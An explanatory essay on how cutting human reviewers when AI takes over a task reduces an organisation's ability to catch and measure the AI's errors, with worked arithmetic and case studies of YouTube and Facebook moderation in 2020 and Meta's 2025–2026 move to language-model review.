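# How replacing operators with AI removes the people who catch its errors

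## How people catch automated errors, and what staff cuts take away

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check its output, correct errors and stop it if necessary. Laws and company policies rely on this oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and deal with anomalies, and Naito (2026) observes in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules presuppose reviewers who can scrutinise what they approve, whatever the volume. But organisations often bring in AI to save on staff, and the staff who did a task by hand were usually among those who noticed when something went wrong. The problem arises in content moderation, customer service, radiology and aviation, and has no general answer, because an AI may also make far fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

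An escaped error is an AI mistake that nobody in the organisation catches before it takes effect. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that human checking finds, and oversight capacity is the number of AI outputs that staff can check properly in a given period. Cutting reviewers lowers oversight capacity almost by definition. Whether it also lets more errors escape depends on the AI, the people who stay, and how mistakes were found before the cut.

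### How mistakes come to light

The most visible way people catch automated errors is assigned review, in which someone's job is to look at outputs. YouTube, for example, says that in most cases its automated systems only flag a video, and a trained reviewer evaluates it before the company acts. Some fields use a stricter form. In double reading, two radiologists examine each screening image independently. In independent inspection, someone other than the person who did a piece of safety-critical work checks it. Review can also start before the output is finished. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents to write software, and found that they set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the code afterwards. The developers also took shortcuts, such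 as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Assigned reviewers, however diligent, cannot catch some errors by checking the draft alone. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A reviewer can catch an invented citation by looking it up. But if the tool has missed a controlling precedent, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing, and the reviewer can find it only by doing the research again. So for some kinds of work, reviewing drafts catches only a limited share of errors, and catching more requires people who still do the work.

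Operators provide incidental detection, meaning they notice faults while doing their work, without being assigned to look for them. Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that industrial control room operators who run a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for the task, though they may be poor at noticing changes in others.

For *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 staff at three Sydney hospitals about mistakes that the electronic medication system had made possible, such as a doctor picking the wrong dose from a drop-down list. Nurses mostly found these mistakes when checking an order before giving the drug, and pharmacists when reviewing prescriptions. Both groups had a duty to check the prescription, but nobody had asked them to audit the software. The informatics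 team that maintained the system depended on their reports, and one member said that nothing else would have alerted the team. The team also searched for patterns each month, but it used records of pharmacists' interventions, so these searches also depended on pharmacists noticing problems.

In earlier research at two hospitals, which Kinlay and colleagues cite, investigators found 493 such errors, of which staff had previously detected only 13%. Incidental detection misses many errors, but it is valuable because it sometimes catches faults that nobody has designed a check for.

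Fraud offers a looser comparison, but with much larger numbers. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the cases and internal audit 15%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24% of all the cases, more than internal audit did. The comparison is limited because fraudsters behave in ways that make colleagues suspicious and software does not, and nobody can count the frauds that stayed hidden. Still, the figures suggest that much of what an organisation learns about its own failures comes from staff outside the audit department.

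Customers may find errors that staff miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services, where automatic monitors reported most incidents. Part of the gap arose because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But users often had to report wrong answers themselves, after they had already received them.

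Human labelling, the least noticed of the three routes, produces an error rate instead of a correction. Someone has to decide which outputs are wrong before anyone can calculate that rate. For example, YouTube's Violative View Rate estimates the share of views that go to videos breaking the platform's rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions into the estimate. In *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, YouTube called this the best way to see where it needs to improve. Human evaluation is common elsewhere too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on it.

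### Fewer checks

A staff cut can reduce the number of checks, leave less skilled people doing them, and end the measurement of how often the AI is wrong. These losses can happen separately. A firm that keeps only its best reviewers does fewer checks but retains their skill. Another may hold its headcount steady with newcomers who have never done the task, and a third may keep every reviewer but disband the small team that labelled samples to measure the error rate.

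The loss of checks is a matter of arithmetic. Naito writes the condition for real review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one proper check takes, and C is the reviewer time available. When the condition fails, either some outputs go unchecked or each gets a hastier look, and in both cases the catch rate falls. Let p be the AI's error rate and d the catch rate. The AI then makes Vp errors in the period. Staff find Vpd of them, and Vp(1−d) escape.

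Naito was concerned about growth in V at patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets outsiders submit more than reviewers can read. A staff cut breaks the same condition by shrinking C. Naito reasonably calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutions. The two error formulas hold by definition, but they don't show how steeply d drops once reviewers are overloaded. Patent examination offers some evidence that it does drop. Naito cites research by Frakes and Wasserman, which found that examiners searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones after promotions that left them fewer hours per application.

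Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer takes three minutes to check a decision and catches 90% of the errors they see. In six hours of checking a day, each reviewer gets through 120 decisions, so checking all 10,000 requires 84 reviewers. Together they catch 180 errors a day and miss 20.

Now the organisation keeps 20 reviewers, who check decisions chosen at random. They cover 2,400 a day, or 24% of the total, so the overall catch rate falls to 0.24 × 0.9, or 21.6%.

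| Reviewers | AI error rate | Decisions checked a day | Errors recorded a day | Errors escaped a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 2% | 10,000 | 180 | 20 |
| 20 | 2% | 2,400 | 43 | 157 |
| 20 | 1% | 2,400 | 22 | 78 |
| 20 | 0.26% | 2,400 | 6 | 20 |

Escaped errors rise almost eightfold, from 20 to about 157, while recorded errors fall by 76%, from 180 to 43. A manager who follows only the error log will conclude that the AI has improved a great deal, although it has not changed. The number of recorded errors is Vpd, so a lower d reduces it just as a lower p would.

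If the AI then halves its error rate, about 78 errors still escape each day, nearly four times as many as before the cut. For the cut to do no harm, 10,000 × p × 0.784 must fall to 20, so the error rate p must fall to about 0.26%, roughly an eighth of its original value.

As long as the decisions to be checked are chosen at random, an organisation can avoid this illusion by reporting the share of checked decisions found wrong instead of the count. Forty-three errors in 2,400 checks is 1.8%, the same share that the 84 reviewers found in 10,000, so the reported figure would show no improvement.

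The remedy fails if the reviewers respond to the cut by hurrying. Twenty people who try to look at all 10,000 decisions have 43 seconds for each. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a rule from search theory, in which the chance of not yet having found a fault decays exponentially with the time spent looking. If a three-minute check finds 90% of errors, then by this rule a 43-second check finds about 42%. That overstates what hurried reviewers would find, since the rule allows no time for opening a case and working out what it is about. Even at 42%, about 115 errors would escape. This is fewer than under random sampling, but the share of checked decisions found wrong would drop from 1.8% to about 0.85%, so the rate would be misleading as well as the count.

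Reviewers could also check the AI's least confident decisions first. This helps, perhaps a lot, but in the example with 20 reviewers and a 2% error rate, the 2,400 decisions they check would have to include all 200 errors to keep the number of missed errors at 20. At a 1% error rate, they would have to include 89 of the 100 errors. The amount of review a system needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

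### Less skilled checkers

The example assumes that a careful check finds a fixed 90% of errors, but that share may well change. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why it might. She wrote about the control of industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

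Taking over from an automated process requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who has spent a long time watching the process may handle it like a beginner, overcorrecting and then having to correct the correction. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because they build it by acting on the process and seeing the result. To take over, they also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone called in suddenly starts without it. Because operators are called in when something is already wrong, they need more skill than usual after losing some of what they had.

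Bainbridge thought monitoring, as usually conceived, was close to impossible. Even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the organisation installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, but then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge argued that a person can at best decide whether the machine's decisions look acceptable overall.

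She wrote that the first automated plants were monitored by former manual operators and relied on skills that later generations would not have. If the same holds for AI, the remaining reviewers are at their best just after a staff cut, because they recently did the work themselves, and an organisation that judges the cut on its first year will judge it too favourably. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on training, though budgets tend to give them less.

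Bainbridge's argument applies only partly here. Much of it concerns emergencies that leave seconds or minutes to act, while a reviewer with a doubtful insurance decision can usually set it aside and think. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But she assumed throughout that an operator was still present, so an organisation that also cuts its reviewers faces the problem she described with fewer people to deal with it.

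Later writers have named two of the mechanisms. One is skill loss, the decline in a person's ability to do or judge a task after a machine takes it over. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* illustrates it with a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, and asks when that lawyer stops noticing that a clause is missing. The consultancy Great Circle similarly argues that engineers who keep computer systems running learn what a healthy system looks like as a side effect of routine maintenance, and stop learning it when AI does the maintenance. This argument rests on professional experience, not measurements, but it fits the hospital evidence on where incidental detection comes from.

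Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. Unlike the bored operators Bainbridge described, who don't look at the evidence, a person with automation bias may look at it and still defer to the machine. Skill loss probably makes people more likely to defer, because those who doubt their own judgement have less reason to disagree with the machine. Experiments have measured both effects, and the results vary by task.

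Skill also matters if an organisation has to switch the AI off and do the work by hand. The staff it would need for this are its fallback capacity. Reviewers could step in, but 20 of them cannot do by hand what a whole department did before, and they may not know how if they have only ever reviewed. An organisation without fallback capacity may keep running an AI it knows is faulty because the alternative is to stop work.

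### No measurement

An organisation can lose the ability to estimate p and d, because both estimates depend on people labelling outputs as right or wrong. Once those people are gone, the organisation tends to keep using the last known error rate, even if the model, the customers or the rules have changed since.

A stale belief has a cost, and Lijo puts a figure on it. In his model a worker decides how long to check a draft according to how often the worker believes the AI errs. Let κ be the average time it takes to find a fault that is there, and suppose the worker believes the AI to be m times more reliable than it is. So long as the AI errs often enough that the worker still does some checking, the expected loss per task, counting the later cost of the errors that slip through, is

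κ(m − 1 − ln m)

When κ is five minutes, a worker who overestimates the AI's reliability tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes a task but actually loses 33.5. Underestimating it tenfold wastes only about seven minutes on needless checking. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumptions about how people search, but he shows that for any pattern of detection, a worker who trusts the AI too much never checks longer or lets fewer errors through than one who judges its reliability correctly.

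The catch rate is harder to measure than the error rate, because a reviewer who misses an error leaves no record of having missed it. The usual method is to plant known errors, called seeded faults, among real outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. If they find 18 of 20, that is some evidence of a 90% catch rate, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones. Naito recommends periodic audits of this kind to show when detection is getting worse. Bainbridge warned against a related idea, making the machine fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because she thought operators would stop trusting it. Planting a few errors that reviewers know to expect seems less likely to have that effect, but her warning is a reason to keep the number small.

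Seeding faults and labelling both require someone who knows the right answer. If everyone who knows the task first-hand has left, the organisation can still calculate an error rate, but it will only measure how often less skilled people disagree with the AI.

### When fewer checks leave fewer errors

None of this shows that cutting staff makes things worse overall, because few organisations ever had a second person look at every decision, as the comparison with 84 reviewers assumes. Suppose that before the AI arrived, people made the 10,000 daily decisions by hand, got 3% of them wrong, and nobody checked their work. Then 300 errors went uncaught every day, compared with 157 for the AI with 20 reviewers and 200 for the AI with none. The organisation could therefore dismiss every reviewer and still serve its customers better than it used to. Kinlay and colleagues' study of the Sydney hospitals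 likewise starts from the finding that electronic medication systems reduce medication errors overall, even though they introduce new ones.

Lijo derives the error rate below which checking an AI's output takes more time than it saves. The threshold is κ/(c − R), where κ is the average number of minutes needed to find a fault that is there, c is the minutes needed to put right an error that escapes, and R is the minutes needed to fix one that is caught. If finding a fault takes five minutes, fixing it takes ten, and cleaning up after an escape takes ten hours, the threshold is about 0.85%. By this reckoning, an AI with a lower error rate should run unchecked. The threshold is far higher for slips that take only a few minutes to put right, and reviewing every output for them would waste staff time.

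Naito offers two replies. First, where errors do serious harm, their absolute number is what counts, and cheap AI tends to increase the volume of work. If volume triples while the error rate halves, errors rise by half. Second, when errors become rare, the people still looking for them miss a larger share, so d may fall as p does. The first reply is strong where volume is open-ended, as with patent applications, but much weaker where it is not. Naito acknowledges this for medical diagnosis by a fixed staff, where the caseload sets the volume. The second is a reason to expect less from the remaining reviewers, but an AI that makes very few errors can still leave fewer uncaught errors even if reviewers catch none.

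The case for fewer checkers is therefore sound if the error rate is low enough, but someone has to establish that it is. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that an AI is below his 0.85% threshold takes 352 audited drafts in a row without an error. For the 0.26% rate at which cutting reviewers from 84 to 20 does no harm, the same method takes about 1,300 clean checks, assuming each check has a one in ten chance of missing an error. An AI with an error rate of exactly 0.26% would usually fail this test, so an AI would probably need a rate well below that to pass. At three minutes each, the 1,300 checks would take one reviewer eleven days, and someone would have to repeat them whenever the model or the mix of cases changes.

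## YouTube and Facebook in 2020, when reviewers were sent home

In March 2020 YouTube and Facebook lost much of their review capacity when the Covid-19 pandemic closed the offices where people judged whether posts and videos broke the rules. When a company cuts reviewers because its software has improved, the effect of the cut is hard to separate from the effect of the software. Here the loss was unrelated to how good the software was, so the episode comes close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event makes the change that a researcher would otherwise have to arrange.

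YouTube had more than 10,000 reviewers, according to the online video news site Tubefilter (2020). Facebook (2020) told a British parliamentary committee that around half of its 35,000 safety and security staff reviewed content. Many of these reviewers could not do the same work from home. On a press call on 18 March 2020, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people who review posts about suicide all day need the mental health support and enforced breaks that the offices provided, and that some of the work involved private data. Facebook moved the most sensitive material to full-time employees and kept paying its contractors, even those who could not work.

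Both companies already used classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post or video is to break a rule. At YouTube, these normally only flagged videos for review. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, preventing wrongful removals.

Facebook's software removed a post automatically when its confidence was very high and sent doubtful cases to reviewers. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of this work, said on Facebook's press call of 12 May 2020 that reviewers also handled posts that users had reported and used software to search the site for violations. Facebook then used the reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers.

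### YouTube's choice to remove too much

YouTube had too few people to review flagged videos. It could remove only those they had time to check, leaving more harmful videos up, or let the software remove videos unchecked, taking down many harmless ones. It chose the second option, and for violent extremism and child safety it knowingly accepted lower accuracy. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in a quarter. The totals below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the percentages are calculated from them.

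| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals doubled, but reinstatements nearly quadrupled. If the owners of wrongly removed videos were as likely to appeal as before, and appeal reviewers judged as they had before, wrongful removals also nearly quadrupled. Their actual number is much less certain. At least 161,000 removals were wrong by YouTube's own judgement, and the total was almost certainly below about 5.7 million. That would be the total if appealed videos were typical of all removed videos, but people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal. The published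 figures don't narrow the range any further. The *Financial Times* wrote that a "significant proportion" of the removed videos had broken no rules (excerpted in Nieman Lab, 2020).

In March 2020, YouTube warned creators that it would remove some videos that broke no rules. It said it would not issue strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was highly confident that they violated its policies. A strike is a penalty against a channel, and repeated strikes can end the channel. Under this policy, a creator would usually lose a video but keep their channel when a classifier made a mistake. YouTube also put extra resources into appeals, although it had warned in March that they would take longer.

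YouTube in effect moved some of its checking from before removal to after it. This saved a lot of work, because there was only one appeal for every 35 removals. But reviewers saw these videos only after they had been taken down, and only if their owners appealed. Some owners probably had little reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reported that 42% of the removed videos had never been viewed, and without a strike there was no penalty to contest.

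Appeals also reveal only wrongful removals, since nobody appeals when YouTube leaves a harmful video up. YouTube continued to track that second kind of error with its Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. Google gives the rate as 0.17–0.20% in the first quarter of 2020 and 0.18–0.21% in the second, so doubling removals did not measurably reduce it. Many of the extra removals may have been harmless videos, or videos that hardly anyone would have watched, or the supply of bad videos may have grown. By this measure the software worked well despite the loss of much of YouTube's review capacity, and the people harmed were the uploaders whose videos were wrongly removed.

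The measurement took few people. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google paid for, describes daily samples of thousands of views and uses 4,000 a day as a figure in line with YouTube's practice. At three minutes a check, the pace assumed in the earlier example, about 34 reviewers could check that many views in a day. Barnett found the sampling statistically sound but did not assess how good the reviewers' judgements were.

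### Facebook's missing measurements

Facebook, by contrast, had its reduced workforce prioritize first reviews of serious reports over appeals of earlier decisions. Users could still register disagreement, but a notice quoted in WITNESS's *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020) warned them that the company probably would not look again. Appeals fell to almost nothing in the second quarter. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, wrote that Facebook still reviewed many of the disagreements and restored posts where appropriate.

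The figures below count items Facebook "took action on", mostly by removing them or covering them with a warning. They come from Rosen's August report, Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

| Items acted on, 2020 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
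|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

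Zuckerberg had promised more people for areas including suicide and self-injury, yet action on that content fell by almost half on Facebook and by nearly four-fifths on Instagram. Rosen explained that Facebook relied heavily on people in these areas, both to review posts and to improve the software that finds identical or near-identical copies. If a reviewer's decision on one post leads the software to remove many copies, losing that reviewer also reduces automatic removals.

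The Facebook figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Action on suicide and self-injury content had already dropped from 5 million items in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and reviewers were in their offices for most of that quarter, so something other than staffing can evidently change this number a lot. Instagram's figures fit Rosen's explanation better, because they rose by 40% in the first quarter, fell sharply in the second and recovered in the third.

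There were also gains. Action on hate speech more than doubled on Facebook and quadrupled on Instagram, and action on terrorist content on Facebook rose from 6.3 to 8.7 million items. Rosen credited better classifiers and their extension to more languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. Software found 95% of the removed hate speech before any user reported it, up from 89%. Facebook does not seem to have raised that share just by ignoring user reports, since the number of hate speech items that users reported first stayed at a little over a million.

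But a count of actions cannot show how much a company missed, because it depends on both the amount of rule-breaking material and the share that gets caught. Facebook acted on 41% less violent and graphic content, which could mean that people posted less of it or that Facebook missed more. Prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content, would help distinguish these explanations. Facebook estimates it much as YouTube does, by having reviewers label a sample. Rosen called it perhaps the company's most important metric, because any violating post in the sample is one that Facebook missed or reached too late.

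Zuckerberg told reporters in May that Facebook had "stopped sampling and labeling content for measurement" to concentrate on removing harmful posts. For the second quarter, the company could not calculate the prevalence of violent and graphic content or of adult nudity. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gave an upper limit for suicide and self-injury content of 0.05% of views, but the true share could have doubled without exceeding that limit, and nobody outside the company would have known. Facebook had never published a prevalence figure for hate speech. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the jump to 22.5 million came from better detection, more hate speech or wrongful removals, and because there were hardly any appeals, there was little evidence of how many removals were wrongful.

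The loss of prevalence figures matters more than the fall in removals in any one category. A company can see a drop in removals and respond by moving staff. Without prevalence figures, Facebook could not tell whether its emergency arrangements were letting more violent content through, just when it had most reason to expect mistakes. Its decision to stop measuring is easy to understand, since reviewers remove almost nothing harmful while they are labelling a sample. But YouTube's experience suggests that Facebook could have kept measuring with only a small part of its workforce.

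Facebook still found some wrongful removals. According to Gizmodo, it restored 533,000 items it had removed as terrorist content and 135,000 as organised hate, all without an appeal. Because these numbers are so large, Facebook probably found a few faults that affected many posts and reversed the removals in bulk. A fault that affects only scattered posts would be much harder to find this way.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only three companies that published prevalence figures: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

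### Other changes in the same months

The loss of reviewers was sudden and had an outside cause, but YouTube changed its removal policy at the same time. If it had removed only what people could check, wrongful removals might have fallen and missed violations might have risen. The second-quarter figures therefore reflect both the shortage of reviewers and a decision to remove more, though YouTube is unlikely to have made that decision if its reviewers had been at work.

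The material also changed. Zuckerberg described a surge in use, and people were posting false cures and fraudulent offers of masks that the classifiers had rarely processed before, so some extra errors would probably have occurred even with every reviewer present. By 12 May, most of Facebook's reviewers were working from home, so for about half of the second quarter the company mainly lacked people who could handle the most sensitive posts.

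The number of appeals is a weak measure of how accurate YouTube's removals were. Less than 3% of removals were appealed, and appeals had been rising before the offices closed. Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) reported 108,779 in the last quarter of 2019 and 166,000 in the next, although Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the company later revised how it counted them. The share of appeals that succeeded is better evidence. It was 22% in late 2019 and 25% in early 2020, then 50% in the first full quarter without normal review. That jump is hard to explain unless the removals had become less accurate.

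A better test would be to have people judge a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone had appealed. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since adopted such a measure, which it calls precision. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. A similar figure for the spring of 2020 would have given an estimate of YouTube's wrongful removals instead of a very wide range.

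The classifiers of 2020 were also much weaker than current systems. In early 2021 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said that comments had been a big challenge for the software, because the meaning of "This is great news" depends on whether it appears under a birth announcement or news of a death, though the software was getting better at them. The language models that Meta has since begun to use in place of reviewers handle such context far better, so the error rates of 2020 are a poor guide to theirs. Software can now do much of the labelling too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels the daily sample and the company validates the model against a "gold set" of reference labels. This could make it much cheaper to keep measuring prevalence through a staff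 cut, as long as someone who knows the rules keeps the reference labels correct and up to date.

### After the reviewers returned

YouTube had begun bringing more reviewers back by September 2020. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the machines could not be as precise as people (Tubefilter, 2020). The Violative View Rate was 0.15–0.17% in the third quarter, slightly lower than in the second, but it had returned to 0.19–0.21% by the second quarter of 2021, so a change of this size may have nothing to do with staffing. Wrongful removals show a clearer difference over the long run. In a later quarter, apparently the last of 2024, Google counted 9.5 million removals and 482,000 appeals, of which 15% succeeded. Reinstatements were 0.8% of removals, close to the early 2020 level.

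Facebook's action on suicide and self-injury content recovered as reviewers returned. *Facebook transparency report q4 2020 harassment hate takedowns*, a Verge article from February 2021, reports that the company acted on 2.5 million such items on Facebook and 3.4 million on Instagram in the last quarter of 2020, and that it credited increased moderation. Hate speech removals did not fall back when reviewers returned, which suggests that the software had really improved and that the gains were not a by-product of the reviewers' absence.

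Facebook also resumed measurement. In *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, Kantor (2020) announced the company's first prevalence figure for hate speech, about 0.10% of views in the third quarter, based on the judgements of reviewers in different languages and regions. By the fourth quarter this had fallen to 0.07–0.08%, and the prevalence of violent content had fallen from 0.07% to 0.05%. Facebook could now show that people were seeing less of this material, although Rosen attributed the decline mainly to changes in how the site ranked posts.

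Even after reviewers returned, some faults took time to find. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), a press call that covered the last quarter of 2020 despite its title, disclosed an error in the software that matches copies of known images. The error began in mid-November and caused Facebook to miss child nudity and exploitation material. Rosen said only that the company had discovered it "later", and on 11 February Facebook was still going back to remove what it had missed. Facebook acted on less of this material that quarter, partly because of the error and partly because some viral posts had stopped circulating. It could not have separated the two causes from the count alone.

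## Meta's replacement of content reviewers with language models, 2025–2026

Facebook brought its reviewers back after the closures of 2020. In 2026 its parent company, Meta, set out to replace many of them permanently with large language models, which it says make fewer mistakes than people do. The change is a very large test of the argument for having fewer checkers, although most of the measurements so far are Meta's own.

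### From experiment to half of all review requests

WYSU (2025) reported in May 2025 that Meta was relying more on AI to enforce its content rules. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Many of its reviewers work for these vendors, which include Accenture (Bloomberg Law, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Meta promised to deploy the new systems only after they had consistently outperformed its existing methods.

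Two months later Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its employees. Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) adds that the company planned to move 7,000 others to AI projects and had closed 6,000 open positions. It is unclear how many of the people laid off had worked on moderation. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say which teams were shrinking. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from APC, a network of digital rights groups, says the cuts included members of integrity teams, which deal with disinformation, hate speech and harassment, but gives no number. Umar Ruhi of the University of Ottawa lists content operations among the roles cut, and warns that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs that have more to do with costs. The 8,000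 would not include reviewers who work for vendors, because they are not Meta employees.

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Accounts of the article disagree about when the models reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, while Social Media Today (2026) and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) give it as the share at the time of the report. The later date is more plausible, because in March 2026 Meta still described itself as experimenting with the new systems.

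Half of review requests is much less than half of all moderation. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter on misinformation, notes that Meta took down more than 20 million violent or graphic posts in the second quarter of 2025 and caught 97% of them before they reached users, probably with software. The language models are taking over cases that Meta would otherwise have sent to a person, which are presumably harder than average.

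In August, Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), revealed that Meta had considered going much further. Under a plan called Project OT, AI would do much of the company's daily work and smaller groups of people would oversee it. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with layoffs in May and November. Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round the night before the May layoffs. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that Meta confirmed the 60% figure for some teams but would not identify them, so the plan is not evidence that Meta meant to cut its moderation staff by that much.

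In November, employees told the *Guardian* that they were working in "skeleton teams". Summaries of the interviews differ on how small the teams were. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some had half or two-thirds of their former staff left, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. Employees said that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that broke no rules. One employee repeatedly tried to contact particular teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

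That last complaint is about more than workload, because a Meta employee who notices a fault needs someone to report it to. When nurses in the Sydney hospitals happened to notice faults, it helped because an informatics team received their reports and could change the software. The interviews cannot show how common the faults at Meta are, since employees see only part of the system and those who speak to a newspaper are probably unhappier than most.

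### Meta's evidence that the models do better

Meta told the *Guardian* that on average its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, requires the model to meet accuracy benchmarks, and keeps tracking its accuracy afterwards. People write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the decisions with the most serious consequences, including the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account.

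Improving both measures at once is a substantial result, because a platform can always find more violations by removing more posts, as YouTube did in 2020, but it then removes more harmless ones too. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, models that matched Meta's averages would remove 99 posts correctly and 8.7 wrongly, and the wrongful share would fall from 10% to about 8%.

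Early results in some areas were much better than that. Meta says its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. The systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Automation also spares people some very unpleasant work. According to RMIT's newsletter, 140 former moderators at one consultancy were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder.

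The good results also make the average harder to interpret. If the 13% average includes an area where mistakes fell by over 60%, the average improvement elsewhere must be below 13%, and the models may be worse than the reviewers in some areas. Meta's statement did not include a breakdown by area or language, the underlying error rates or the number of decisions tested. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, welcomed the possible benefits but urged Meta to publish its test results and audit how the models actually perform.

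It is also uncertain which model the averages describe. heise online reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% in June, July and November, and in November it attributed them to its latest tests. A result for Gemini would be weak evidence of how Muse Spark performs. Some insiders told the *Financial Times* that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta disputes.

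### Limits of an average error rate

An average error rate counts every mistake equally, whether it hides a joke for a day or permanently deletes a business's account. Suppose reviewers make 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and five of those are wrongful permanent bans. A model that makes 13% fewer mistakes would make 435, but 20 of those could be wrongful permanent bans, four times as many as before. Rare errors are also hard to measure. A sample expected to contain five wrongful bans could easily contain two or nine by chance, so Meta would need far larger samples, or samples made up only of bans, to know whether the models handle bans better.

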